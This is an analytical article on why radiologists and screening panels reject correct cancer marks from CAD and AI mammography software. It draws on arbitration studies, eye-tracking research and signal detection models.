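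Earlier mammograms are a more promising one. Images from the previous screen were available for 75.3% of the 93 women, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. Where the panels had such images, they said that these had changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cases, against 60.0% of all AI-arm arbitrations. (The paper's discussion gives 48.4% instead of 50.5%, and 71% instead of 65.7%. The figures here are from its results section.)

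Women whose AI recall was overruled were much more likely to have earlier images, but when those images were available, they were only slightly more likely to sway the panel. They still swayed it for 65.7% of the roughly 70 overruled cases that had them, which is 46 women, or about half of the 93. The AI does not analyse earlier images, and the readers may have discounted its opinion because they knew that. The panels may also have seen no change since the last screen, which was the Scottish panel's reason for more than half of its dismissals.

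The AI's recall rates fit this explanation. Kelly and colleagues found that at women's first screens, when there are no earlier images, the AI recalled 7.1% of women and the first human reader recalled 11.8%. At later screens, the AI had a higher recall rate than the human readers. Panels that learned to be wary of the AI when earlier images were available would often have been right.

Readers also rated their satisfaction with the AI's assessment of each case. They were somewhat or very dissatisfied in 87% of the 93 overruled cases and in 48% of all AI-arm arbitrations. These ratings are very weak evidence of why readers overruled the AI, because the same pair gave the rating and made the decision, and a pair that has just rejected the AI's recall will naturally report being dissatisfied with it.

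In a survey after the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Four chose the middle option, one trusted it very much and one did not trust it at all. Asked when the AI was unreliable, 12 readers said it overcalled calcifications and 12 mentioned cases with earlier images. Six gave both answers, so 18 of the 21 had at least one specific complaint. These look more like opinions formed by working with the AI than a general dislike of machines. But the readers could judge the AI's boxes only by whether they agreed with them, which is a poor guide to whether the AI has seen something they have not. Warren and colleagues suggest giving readers feedback on cancer outcomes.

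### Did the panels distrust the AI?

The number of arbitrations rose because the AI's recalls overlapped less with the first reader's than the second reader's had, and at most centres the second reader could see what the first had decided. *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor* (Manthorpe, 2026), a Sky News report, instead attributed the rise to doctors finding it harder to trust the AI's evaluations, and was more confident about the cause than the researchers were. Distrust can't have caused the rise, because the first readers gave their opinions years before the experiment without seeing the AI's, and a fixed rule determined which women went to the panel.

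Manthorpe also wrote that the researchers often put the 93 decisions down to confusion about the AI's approach. But the researchers wrote that "perhaps" readers cannot see why the AI is recommending a recall, and they offered this as one possibility after discussing the earlier images.

The study's numbers allow a partial check on whether panels distrusted the AI. Subtracting the AI's recalls from the AI arm's totals leaves 19 women with later cancers whom the first reader had wanted to recall and the AI had not. The panels sent home 13 of them (68%), compared with 80 of the 105 whom the AI had recalled (76%). That difference is negligible with only 19 women in one group, so the comparison gives little evidence that panels trusted the AI less than a first reader whom it had contradicted.

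The screen-detected cancers suggest trust in the AI, not distrust. By the same subtraction, the first reader had recalled 17 women with these cancers whom the AI had passed, and the panels sent 11 of them home. Clinicians had diagnosed these cancers at the time. Some were no doubt subtle, but a normal AI result, which appeared as a mammogram with no boxes, seems likely to have helped persuade the panels that nothing was there. Readers in the older experiments responded the same way to a CAD printout with no marks.

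None of this rules out distrust of the AI, since the panels always knew which opinion came from it, as did the panels in Stockholm. Warren and colleagues considered the source impossible to hide because the AI's boxes appeared on the images, while the human opinions were on paper.

### How far the result carries

The panels' decisions did not affect anyone's care, and as with the older reader studies, it is hard to say which way this biased the result. Both arms were arbitrated under the same conditions, which protects the comparison between them but not the dismissal rates themselves.

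The study counted a cancer as detected by an arm if the panel recalled a woman who was diagnosed within 39 months. But if the clinic had called her back in 2016, further tests might have found nothing, especially if the AI's box was in the wrong place. Accepting all 93 of the AI's correct recalls would have raised the AI arm's sensitivity from 49.2% to 62.1% by the study's measure. Accepting only the 48 with a box on a cancer would have raised it to 55.9%, and even that assumes a biopsy could have found every one of those cancers.

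For 954 women, the panels' records showed the original reader's opinion but not which part of the mammogram had concerned that reader. Leaving these women out did not change the main result.

The study tested version 1.2 of one AI, with a threshold chosen for each centre from 10,000 of its own past cases. Warren and colleagues suggest showing readers the type of abnormality and the score for each box, which this version did not display, and having the AI analyse earlier images too. They also suggest sending women with very high AI scores straight to recall, without arbitration. That would probably recover some of the 13 screen-detected cancers, but it would help less with the later ones if, as seems likely, faint cancers tend to get lower scores.

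Newer images could make the panels' task harder. When Kelly and colleagues ran the same AI silently at the same two services in the winter of 2023–24, it flagged 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the AI still flagged 6.7% and 10%. At those rates, a live panel would have seen many more false alarms for each correct recall than the panels in the experiment did. Raising the threshold again would have reduced the false alarms, but the AI would then have caught fewer later cancers.

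The readers were inexperienced, and with practice they might learn which boxes to take seriously, or they might learn that most boxes are wrong and look at them less carefully.

EDITH, a British trial of several AI systems, will test arbitration panels in live screening. In O'Hare's Imperial College London news release, *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, Fiona Gilbert says that the arbitration results will help the trial's designers decide how to handle women whom the AI flags but a human reader considers normal. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, EDITH will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. Its entry in the ISRCTN registry describes a trial that randomises by clinic day and compares two human readers with an AI as second reader or as triage. According to the Health Research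 Authority summary, standard human arbitration will make the final decisions and researchers will follow the women for a further four years. Because that period includes the next screening round, the trial could count correct marks dismissed in live care if it keeps the AI's boxes along with the panels' decisions.

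## Why would a reader reject a mark that is right?

In 24 of the NHS cases where a panel overruled a correct AI recall, the AI had marked only the cancer. In each case, two experienced readers looked at the right place and decided not to recall the woman. Researchers who track radiologists' eye movements had been describing failures of this kind for decades.

### Three ways to miss a cancer

In the 1970s Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, and sorted the misses by what the eyes had done. The review *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes the three kinds of miss:

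- In a search error, the eyes never land on the abnormality.
- In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on, and the reader gives no sign of having noticed anything.
- In a decision error, they stay on it or keep returning, and the reader still reports nothing. Presumably the reader saw something and judged it harmless.

In the chest X-ray work, a miss counted as a recognition error if the reader had looked at the abnormality for less than 600 milliseconds, and as a decision error if they had looked for longer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that, by this rule, about 30% of misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

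The shares of each type of error are similar in mammography. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find when reading mammograms?*, tracked the eye movements of 17 radiologists as they searched 80 mammograms for masses, using a gaze time of 500 milliseconds to separate recognition errors from decision errors. A quarter of the misses were search errors, a quarter were recognition errors and half were decision errors, the same shares that Elizabeth Krupinski found in 1996. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search accuracy* notes other estimates, which put search errors at 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography.

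A single time limit will misclassify some misses because different abnormalities take different times to recognise, as the review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* warns. But the important finding for dismissal, that readers had looked at most of the cancers they missed, does not depend on the limit. In Krupinski's *Influence of experience on scanning strategies in mammography*, six radiologists looked longer at the lesions they missed than at the normal areas they correctly passed over, so something about those lesions had held their attention.

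### What pointing can repair

The forecast in 2000 of a 77% cut in missed cancers makes sense if radiologists miss cancers because they don't look at them. The usual way of classifying errors may have encouraged that idea. In *Errors in Visual Search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman cite estimates that 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors are "perceptual", meaning that the reader did not perceive the abnormality. This category includes recognition errors, in which the reader looks at the abnormality but does not recognize it, as well as search errors, so pointing to the abnormality may not prevent all of them.

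A mark directs the reader's eyes to a spot. That may be enough to correct a search error, because the reader has not yet judged the spot. After a recognition or decision error, the mark sends the reader back to a spot they have already looked at without being convinced it was abnormal.

Suppose that software marks all three kinds of missed cancer equally often, and that readers accept a mark only where they had made a search error. If search errors make up 24% to 36% of misses, readers would dismiss 64% to 76% of the correct marks on cancers they had missed. The Chicago radiologists dismissed 71% and the Tuscan ones at least 66%. The match must be partly luck, since the crude figure for CADET II was only about 45%, and readers surely accept some marks on places they had already looked at. Still, readers could dismiss around 70% of correct marks without any special resistance to computers.

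Li and colleagues tested pointing on its own. Twenty psychology students searched noisy displays of 24 letters for a T among Ls. In half the displays, a yellow square surrounded every letter, so the squares showed where to look and gave no hint about which letter was the T. The squares reduced misses, but only of the faintest Ts. When students missed a faint T without the squares, their eyes had mostly never reached it. With the squares, their eyes got there and quickly left, so the remaining misses were mostly recognition errors. Students also spent less time on each glance when the squares were present. The researchers concluded that the squares sent attention to neglected places and did not improve what happened once it arrived. (Decision errors hardly occur in this task, so the experiment has no bearing on them.)

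In *Blinded review of retrospectively visible unreported breast cancers*, Nodine and Mello-Thoms found a similar result with real cancers and no computer. They compared cancers that radiologists had reported with cancers that were visible only in hindsight. Detailed examination raised accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (where 0.5 is guessing), from 0.73 to 0.88 for the reported cancers, but only from 0.60 to 0.68 for the hindsight ones. The hindsight cancers did not attract long gazes either. A correct mark prompts the reader to examine one place in more detail, which wouldn't help much with cancers like these.

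Marks from current AI seem to do a little more than show radiologists where to look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without an AI that scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100. With the AI, radiologists looked at the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but their eyes did not reach it any sooner (3.8 seconds against 3.4, a difference that chance could explain). They missed 115 cancers in 900 readings, down from 165, although this drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

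If the drop is real, the AI probably helped more by making radiologists look harder at lesions, and sometimes change their minds, than by directing their eyes to neglected places. They were already looking at the lesions within a few seconds.

### Two judgements at one mark

A reader who considers a mark has to combine two pieces of evidence, which can be written as

odds of cancer = odds beforehand × strength of the reader's own look × strength of the mark

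Each "strength" is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the observation is at a cancer than at healthy tissue. The multiplication assumes that the reader's and the software's observations are independent, which is not quite true because both are based on the same image. The reader recalls the woman if the result is high enough.

A reader may dismiss a correct mark because the cancer looks like ordinary tissue to them, or because they give the software less credit than its record deserves. Both cases look the same in the clinic's records, but they need different remedies. Feedback on outcomes might teach readers to trust the software more. It would do much less for a reader who cannot see the cancer even when looking at it, unless that reader learns to accept marks without seeing why.

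### Had the reader already decided?

American radiologists must read the mammogram before they see the CAD marks, so they have already judged it when a mark points to a cancer they overlooked. After a decision error, they may also have a reason for that judgment. In *How Does the Perception of a Lesion Influence Visual Search Strategy in Mammogram Reading?*, Mello-Thoms found that observers who missed a cancer had looked at it and then seemed to try to reconcile it with the surrounding tissue. A mark would then have to overturn a conclusion the reader had put some effort into reaching. The review *Why we still miss breast cancers* lists anchoring, or sticking to a first impression, among the causes of missed cancers and suggests a second opinion as one remedy.

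Readers may reject a correct mark because they have already committed to a verdict. To test this, a researcher could show one group the marks from the start and another group the same marks after they had reached a verdict. If both groups dismissed correct marks equally often, commitment would not be the cause.

Some evidence suggests that readers' commitment to their first judgment is not the main reason they reject correct marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that marks shown after people had finished their own search still reduced misses, though the searchers were novices, who may have had little confidence in their first answer. In PRAIM, German radiologists accepted 48% of the AI alerts that appeared after they had judged a mammogram unsuspicious.

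Readers can dismiss correct marks even when they have no recorded verdict to defend. The NHS arbitration pairs came to the mammograms years after the original readings, and they still dismissed at least 60% of the correct marks on later cancers. They did look at the images before they saw the boxes, so they may already have formed a view. Gommers's team is running reader studies on whether AI findings should appear as soon as a case opens or only on request, according to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*.

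### Hiding the marks until the reader asks

The psychologist Trafton Drew suspected that the way software displays its marks was part of the problem. In a 2012 eye-tracking study, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe had reported that marks could disrupt visual search, making people more likely to miss a target if the software had missed it too. Targets were common in that study, so in *Worse in real life* (2020), Drew, Guthrie and Reback repeated the comparison with rarer targets and then tried a different kind of display.

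AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes an experiment in which 30 students searched 384 artificial images for a perfect T among Ls and imperfect Ts. They searched with and without ordinary CAD marks, in blocks where 50% or 10% of the images had a target. Students were much less likely to find a target that CAD had failed to mark, and the effect was larger when targets were rare. In a second experiment, 31 new students saw the software's finding, in a text box, only after they had clicked on a region. The hidden findings produced a small but significant benefit when targets were rare and none when they were common, and the software's misses no longer did any harm.

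This display cannot prevent search errors, because a person who never looks at a spot will never click on it. It offers a second opinion when the searcher is deciding about a spot, so it could help only with places they already half suspect. The small benefit with rare targets suggests that people do use a correct opinion at that point, which fits Gommers's finding that radiologists looked at lesions longer with the AI but did not reach them sooner.

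The experiment tested students looking for Ts, so it is weak evidence about radiologists. As Kunar points out, Drew's team compared each display only with having no marks, so their results don't show which display leads to fewer misses. In her own experiments, searchers who could choose whether to see the marks did so on only 34% of trials. A clinic that hid its marks might record fewer dismissals only because readers never opened them, and the cancers would still go unnoticed.

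### One view, or no change since last time

Radiologists have some reason to doubt a mark that appears in only one view, because overlapping normal tissue can look like a mass in one view and disappear in the other. Nishikawa found that they rejected such marks more often, but this could instead be because the cancers were faint.

A researcher could separate these explanations by adding a second mark to some of the cancers, chosen at random. If dismissals stayed the same, the lack of a second mark would not be the cause. Three-dimensional mammography offers a rougher check because it reduces overlap. The review *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* suggests that volumetric images may make abnormalities easier to identify once the reader has found them. But it also reports that readers of breast tomosynthesis missed masses mainly through recognition errors, so these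 errors persist even with less overlap.

Earlier images are a stronger reason for rejecting a mark, because they contain information that most of these systems ignore. The Scottish panel cited them for more than half of its dismissals, and panels in the NHS experiment said they influenced about half of the overruled decisions. The panels gave these explanations at the time of the decision, but people aren't always right about why they decided something. If panels that could not see the earlier images dismissed the same correct marks just as often, the explanations would be wrong. If they dismissed fewer, the earlier images would be misleading readers about some cancers, probably slow-growing ones, while still helping them reject thousands of false marks.

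### A mark that gives no reason

Most CAD marks show only a location, without indicating what the software detected or with what level of confidence. A reader who finds nothing there cannot tell a strong mark from a weak one, and so has to treat each as an average mark, which is almost always false.

The CAD system that Gilbert and colleagues tested gave readers a little more to go on, because it drew larger symbols where its score was higher. They split the correctly marked cancers by the size of the largest mark:

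| Type of mark | Size | Recalled | Dismissed | Dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Small | 17 | 7 | 29% |
| Mass | Large | 49 | 3 | 6% |
| Calcifications | Small | 11 | 3 | 21% |
| Calcifications | Large | 13 | 6 | 32% |

(Another ten cancers lacked data on the size or type of mark, and readers dismissed three of those.)

For masses, readers dismissed small marks about five times as often as large ones (p = 0.02). For calcifications, size made no significant difference. Readers were more likely to recall healthy women for large marks of either type than for small ones.

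Larger marks may not themselves cause more recalls, because the software put them on more suspicious-looking lesions. Readers would recall more of those lesions even if every mark were the same size. No one tested the effect of size by varying the mark on a given cancer.

One detail counts slightly against this objection. If size mattered only because it tracked how obvious the cancer was, readers should have dismissed small marks more often where size and obviousness went together. Calcification marks were smaller on cancers that were detected later (p = 0.01), yet readers did not dismiss the small ones more often. For masses, mark size had no significant relation to when the cancer was detected, yet readers did dismiss the small ones more often. This is the reverse of what the objection predicts, and it suggests that readers used the size of a mass mark to judge whether it was right. But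 there were only 33 calcification cases, and the time of detection is a rough guide to how visible a cancer was. Gilbert's team thought readers might recall calcifications whatever the size of the mark, because benign and malignant ones look so alike that biopsy seems the safe choice.

They also cite a smaller study by Taylor and colleagues, in which the software circled its higher-confidence marks and readers tended not to overrule those.

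Showing readers the software's confidence can also make a mark easier to reject. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with an AI that scored each marked region out of 100. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer of these women when they saw the false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, with two marks scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, and two did with it.

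Readers may have taken those low scores as reassurance, though they were also reading the same cases for a second time, which could have changed their answers. If the scores did reassure them, a low score on a faint cancer would do the same, and could be worse than no mark at all. Small mass marks in Gilbert's experiment may have had the same effect. A trial that gave the same lesions high or low scores at random would show whether the scores influence readers. If readers' decisions did not follow the scores, a lack of confidence information would be a poor explanation for dismissals. The trial would not test the effect of showing other reasons for a mark, such as the type of abnormality, which Warren's team suggested showing.

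### Does the reader distrust the source?

If distrust causes dismissals, making people distrust the software more should make them dismiss more correct marks. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* comes closest to testing this. In its second experiment, one group of novices got a strong warning about the software's mistakes and explicit instructions about relying on it. This group made fewer errors than the other group when the mark was wrong, but missed about as many cancers when the mark was right.

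So a warning made people better at rejecting false marks without making them reject true ones. This fits the idea that people use a mark as a reason to look and then judge what they see. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust leads people to dismiss marks indiscriminately.

Novices are a poor stand-in for radiologists here, though, because they had read only a paragraph of instructions, while radiologists have spent years watching software mark blood vessels and skin folds. The cancers shown to novices may also have been easier to accept. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that correct marks cut novices' misses, whereas the cancers in the Chicago experiment were ones that radiologists had already missed in practice.

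The best test with expert readers is Sossavi's French experiment, in which hiding the source made almost no difference to how many of the AI's correct marks second readers dismissed. There were only 13 dismissals, too few to show that the source doesn't matter. The data are compatible with disclosure making dismissal anywhere from a third as common to four times as common. Hiding the source also doesn't remove every kind of distrust, because a reader who sees several poor boxes on one mammogram may discount the good one next to them without knowing who drew it.

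### Unrecognised cancer or distrusted tool?

The eye-tracking evidence suggests that readers reject correct marks mainly because they don't recognise the cancer, at least when it is faint. Readers had already looked at most of the cancers they missed, and a closer look at cancers visible only in hindsight improved their accuracy very little, even with no software to distrust. Gommers's radiologists spent longer on lesions with the AI running, so they were not simply ignoring it. But that average covers all the cancers in the set, including those they found easily, so it would not reveal a minority of marks that they barely glanced at.

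The evidence against distrust is thinner, consisting mainly of a null result in novices and 13 dismissals in France, all involving cancers that screening had found. In Stockholm, the panel recalled women flagged by a single radiologist at three times the rate of women flagged by the AI alone, which suggests distrust. Some of that gap could arise because one radiologist had called the mammogram normal in the first group and two had in the second. The panel may also have found the reason for a colleague's flag easier to see, or given a colleague more credit.

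An experiment could test whether readers reject correct marks because they cannot recognise the cancer or because they distrust the software. Researchers would put correct marks on cancers that radiologists had missed in practice, tell half the readers that the marks came from software and the other half that they came from an experienced colleague, and track the readers' eye movements. If readers cannot recognise the cancers, they will look at the marked spots for a long time and dismiss them equally often under either label. If they distrust the software, they will dismiss fewer of the marks attributed to the colleague, and may look more briefly at those attributed to software.

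A mixed result seems most likely. When a cancer is obvious, the reader can recognize it unaided, so the label hardly matters. When nothing is visible, few readers would recall a woman because of a mark, whoever made it. The label should matter most when the reader sees something but is unsure, and such lesions are probably a large part of the cancers for which a mark could make a difference.

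## How do false marks affect the response to a correct one?

Radiologists have usually rejected thousands of false marks before they see a correct one on a cancer they overlooked, and that experience may lead them to reject the correct mark too. Hospital staff describe a similar problem with electronic alerts, which they call alert fatigue. In AuntMinnie's 2008 conference report *Interactive use of mammo CAD may improve mass detection*, Dutch researcher Nico Karssemeijer says many radiologists have little confidence in CAD because of its poor specificity for masses. If false marks cause radiologists to dismiss correct ones, they should accept more of the correct marks from software that makes fewer false ones.

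### False marks then and now

The older software marked most mammograms. In the Tuscan experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, it placed an average of 2.8 marks on each examination and marked 73 of the 89 examinations from women without cancer. In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020) found the same average a decade later, on 1,832 American screening mammograms from 2011 to 2014. The median was 2. Only 22% of the examinations had no marks, and one had 17.

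For AI readers, researchers more often count flagged women than marks, so the figures below are not all in the same unit.

| System | What the researchers counted | Number per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Older CAD, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* | all marks | 2,800 |
| Older CAD, Schwartz and colleagues | all marks | 2,800 |
| Older CAD, Gilbert and colleagues | false marks | 2,500 |
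| AI, Sossavi and colleagues | false marks | about 1,400 |
| AI, Warren and colleagues | cancer-free women with a box | 70 |
| AI, *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* | women falsely flagged | 62 |

The last row comes from women who had already had cancer in one breast and were having checks on the other. The AI flagged 28 of the 454 who had no new cancer.

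The French figure comes from 304 false marks on the mammograms of 220 women. Not every AI marks less than the older software did. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* reports 3.9 false marks per mammogram for an AI system and warns that radiologists would have to identify and dismiss them. At the University of California, Los Angeles, a commercial AI classed only 58.2% of digital mammograms as low risk, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Imaging Technology News (2025) reported that this AI made more false-positive calls than the radiologists did, especially in its intermediate-risk category.

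The choice of threshold can matter more than the kind of software. The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled results for Transpara, which scores examinations from 1 to 10. The false-positive share was 72% with the threshold at a score of 3 and 11% with it at 9.

A stricter threshold also removes correct marks. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes a test of Lunit's AI, possibly an earlier version than the one used in Stockholm. The AI flagged 35.2% of interval cancers and produced 109 false heatmaps at 89% specificity, compared with 23.5% and 48 at 96%. The stricter threshold removed more than half of the false heatmaps, but also a third of the flags on cancers that radiologists had missed.

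### One missed cancer in 1,000 women

Suppose a reader working alone would miss one cancer in every 1,000 women, the highest rate Nishikawa thought likely, and the software marks that cancer once.

With the older software, a mark on a cancer the reader missed appears among about 2,800 others, so the chance that any given mark is on a missed cancer is about 1 in 2,800. An AI that falsely flags 60 to 70 women and draws one or two boxes for each would make roughly 60 to 140 false marks. At 100 false marks, the chance is about 1 in 100. If each system marks only half of the cancers that readers miss, the chances fall to 1 in 5,600 for the older software and 1 in 200 for the AI.

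A reader with 5,000 mammograms a year would therefore see about 14,000 false marks from the older software, or 500 from the AI, and at most five marks on cancers they had missed.

The AI figure agrees with what happened in live programmes. Panels in Sweden, Hungary and Scotland found 8 to 13 cancers per 1,000 AI flags, or about 1 in 100. (They counted flagged women, not boxes, and they could only count the cancers they accepted.)

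### When is a mark worth acting on?

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, gives a rule for the best threshold. Let p be the chance that a marked spot is cancer before the reader has looked at it. Let B be the benefit of recalling a woman who has cancer instead of sending her home, and C the harm of recalling a woman who does not. Recall is worthwhile when the odds of cancer, multiplied by B, exceed C. The reader's own look changes those odds by its strength, the likelihood ratio from the previous section, so the reader should

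recall if strength of the look > ((1 − p) / p) × (C / B)

The threshold on the right-hand side rises as cancer gets rarer among the marks, and falls as a missed cancer gets worse relative to a needless recall.

B and C depend on how someone values a cancer found, a cancer missed, a needless recall and a correct all-clear. AuntMinnie reported that Nishikawa applied such values to data from a large American trial of digital mammography and concluded that using CAD was beneficial. Different values could change that conclusion.

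Suppose recall is just worthwhile at a 3% chance of cancer, close to the 3.4% average yield that the Stockholm panel accepted when one radiologist had flagged a woman. Then C/B is 3/97, or about 1/32. With 2,800 false marks for each useful one, the threshold is 2,800/32, or about 87. For recall to be worthwhile, what the reader sees at the marked spot must be about 87 times as likely at a cancer as at a false mark. With 100 false marks for each useful one, the threshold falls to about 3.

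How many correct marks would clear that threshold depends on how well the reader can tell cancers from false marks. Suppose that the reader's impressions of each follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. If T is the threshold, the share of correct marks that an ideal reader dismisses is

dismissal rate = Φ(ln(T) / d − d / 2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table applies this formula to three levels of skill, measured by the chance that the reader finds a marked cancer more suspicious than a false mark. The lower two levels, 88% and 68%, are what Nodine and Mello-Thoms measured after detailed examination of cancers that radiologists had reported and cancers visible only in hindsight.

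| Chance of rating the cancer above a false mark | Ideal dismissal rate, 2,800 false marks | Ideal dismissal rate, 100 false marks |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 53% | 14% |
| 88% | 97% | 44% |
| 68% | almost 100% | 92% |

In the first row, with the older software, a reader making the best possible decisions still rejects more than half of the correct marks and all but about four of the 2,800 false ones. Radiologists who reject nearly every mark, like those in Plano who rejected 97.4%, may be following the rule exactly.

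In live CAD reading, readers dismiss between a third and two-thirds of correct marks on cancers they had overlooked, according to the crude estimates. That is the range one would expect if most of those cancers were easy to recognise once marked.

The example is sensitive to the 3% figure. If recall were worthwhile at a 1% chance of cancer, the ideal dismissal rate in the bottom right-hand cell would fall from 92% to 38%. The model also treats all false marks as equally informative, but radiologists can reject some of them, such as marks on blood vessels, almost immediately.

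Some evidence suggests that readers adjust their threshold roughly as the rule requires. When Gilbert and colleagues drew larger symbols for higher software scores, readers recalled 5 of 11 healthy women with a large calcification mark and 2 of 72 with a small one. A higher score means a higher p, so the reader needs less evidence from the image. The extra recalls were mistakes, but they are the kind a reader makes when responding sensibly to a stronger signal.

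### When cancers are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Some of this follows from the threshold rule, since a searcher who expects few targets should demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Searchers may also give up sooner after learning that there is usually nothing to find. The distinction matters for CAD because a mark can send a reader back to a place they skipped but does not lower the threshold they apply there.

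In Drew's experiment with students, the software's failure to mark a target did more harm when targets were rare. But Kunar found that marks still reduced misses of rare targets, which fits the idea that marks help people who would otherwise stop searching too soon.

False marks can also mislead searchers when targets are rare. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, the strong warning helped novices reject wrong marks, and it had a similar effect in a further experiment with rarer targets. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the mark on the image with a message beside it, because a mark captures attention and covers some of the tissue. They found that the wording of the message affected how well people detected rare cancers.

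Gilbert and colleagues tried to prepare readers for the low rate of cancer in screening by having them practise on sets with fewer and fewer cancers. The readers then sent home 93% of the healthy women who had a mark, but only 18% of the women with a mark on a cancer. Readers who ignored the software would have had to find most of the marked cancers unaided to produce those figures. But even the last practice sets had about five times the share of cancers in real screening.

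None of these experiments measured the effect of cancer prevalence on how often radiologists dismiss correct marks. That would require showing the same marked cancers to the same kind of reader in sets with many cancers and in sets with few.

### Experiments that changed the marks

*Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001) comes closest to a direct test of false marks. Seven radiologists read 209 mammogram images from 120 cases, 85 of which had a mass or a cluster of microcalcifications. They read the images once without marks and once under each of four combinations of sensitivity and number of false marks. The images contained 95 abnormalities, so the approximate share of marks that were correct can be calculated from the settings.

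| Share of abnormalities marked | False marks per image | Approximate share of marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 45% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 31% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10% |

(The last column counts each abnormality once, although some probably appeared in two views.)

The most accurate marks improved the radiologists' performance, and it fell as the marks became less accurate. These trends were consistent across all seven radiologists. False marks affected performance more for masses, while the share of abnormalities marked affected it more for microcalcifications. Masses are harder to tell from normal tissue, so a radiologist judging a mass may have to rely more on how often the software is right.

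This is good evidence that false marks do harm, because the experimenters changed the marks and kept the images the same. It is weaker evidence that false marks make radiologists dismiss correct ones, because overall performance can also fall when radiologists accept false marks or miss something that has no mark. Less accurate marks significantly increased the share of abnormalities that radiologists missed in unmarked areas, where there was no correct mark to dismiss. Zheng also concluded that poor software could harm performance in marked areas, so some effect on dismissal is possible.

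Even in the worst of the experiment's four settings, about one mark in ten was correct. A clinic using the older software would have had one useful mark in thousands, so the experiment could understate the effect of false marks in practice.

Another way to reduce the burden is to show a mark only when the reader asks for one. Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, built a workstation on which readers could click on a place to see whether the software had found anything there and how suspicious it was. When four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists used it, their average sensitivity at a low rate of false positives rose from 25.1% to 34.8%, and reading time barely changed (84.7 seconds per case without the software, 85.9 with it).

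*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared marks shown on request with ordinary automatic prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations twice, once with each kind of display. The set had 63 examinations with masses found at screening, 17 with masses that screening had missed, 20 false positives and 100 normal examinations. The researchers scored readers on how well they located the masses while making few false-positive calls. The average score was 0.57 without the software and 0.62 with marks on request (p = 0.009), while automatic prompts made no difference.

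The display on request hid the false marks, but it also showed readers a suspicion score for each finding while they were deciding. Either change could account for the improvement, so the result does not establish that hiding the false marks made readers trust the correct ones. According to Health Imaging, the researchers recommended combining marks on request with a suspicion score. Karssemeijer had argued in 2008 that misinterpretation was a much more common cause of missed cancers than oversight, and a score at the moment of decision addresses misinterpretation directly.

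Kunar found little benefit from marks on request when targets were rare. She pointed out that Hupse's set had many cancers, and that people in her experiments seldom asked for the marks. Marks on request did help in Drew's experiment, but the readers there earned points for good searches and so had a reason to use the marks. A busy radiologist reading hundreds of normal mammograms might behave more like Kunar's participants.

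### Do readers stop looking at the marks?

If false marks wear readers down, readers should pay less attention to each mark as the number of marks increases. Schwartz and colleagues expected this because they thought they read mammograms that way themselves. They measured the time between consecutive signed reports for ten radiologists working at weekends, when there were few interruptions.

Each extra mark lengthened the median reading by 4.35%. If a reading without marks takes 120 seconds, one mark adds about five seconds, 2.8 marks add about 15, and 17 marks roughly double the time. The researchers found no significant levelling-off as marks accumulated, though few examinations had many marks. They estimated that the increase per mark would be between 1.74% and 7.03% for 95% of radiologists, so a radiologist who ignored the marks completely would be unusual.

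Across 1,000 women, that extra time comes to about four hours, for at most one cancer that the reader would otherwise have missed.

The result is only a correlation. The software may put more marks on complicated breasts, which take longer to read anyway, though the researchers adjusted for breast density, the number of images and the radiologist's final assessment. A radiologist can also spend five seconds on a mark and still dismiss it. But the study is evidence against the idea that radiologists dismiss correct marks because they no longer look at any marks.

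AuntMinnie reported that in CADET II, neither the number nor the size of the marks affected whether the single reader recalled the woman. With only 16 dismissed cancers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. In half of the cases where panels in the NHS arbitration study dismissed a correct mark, it was the only box.

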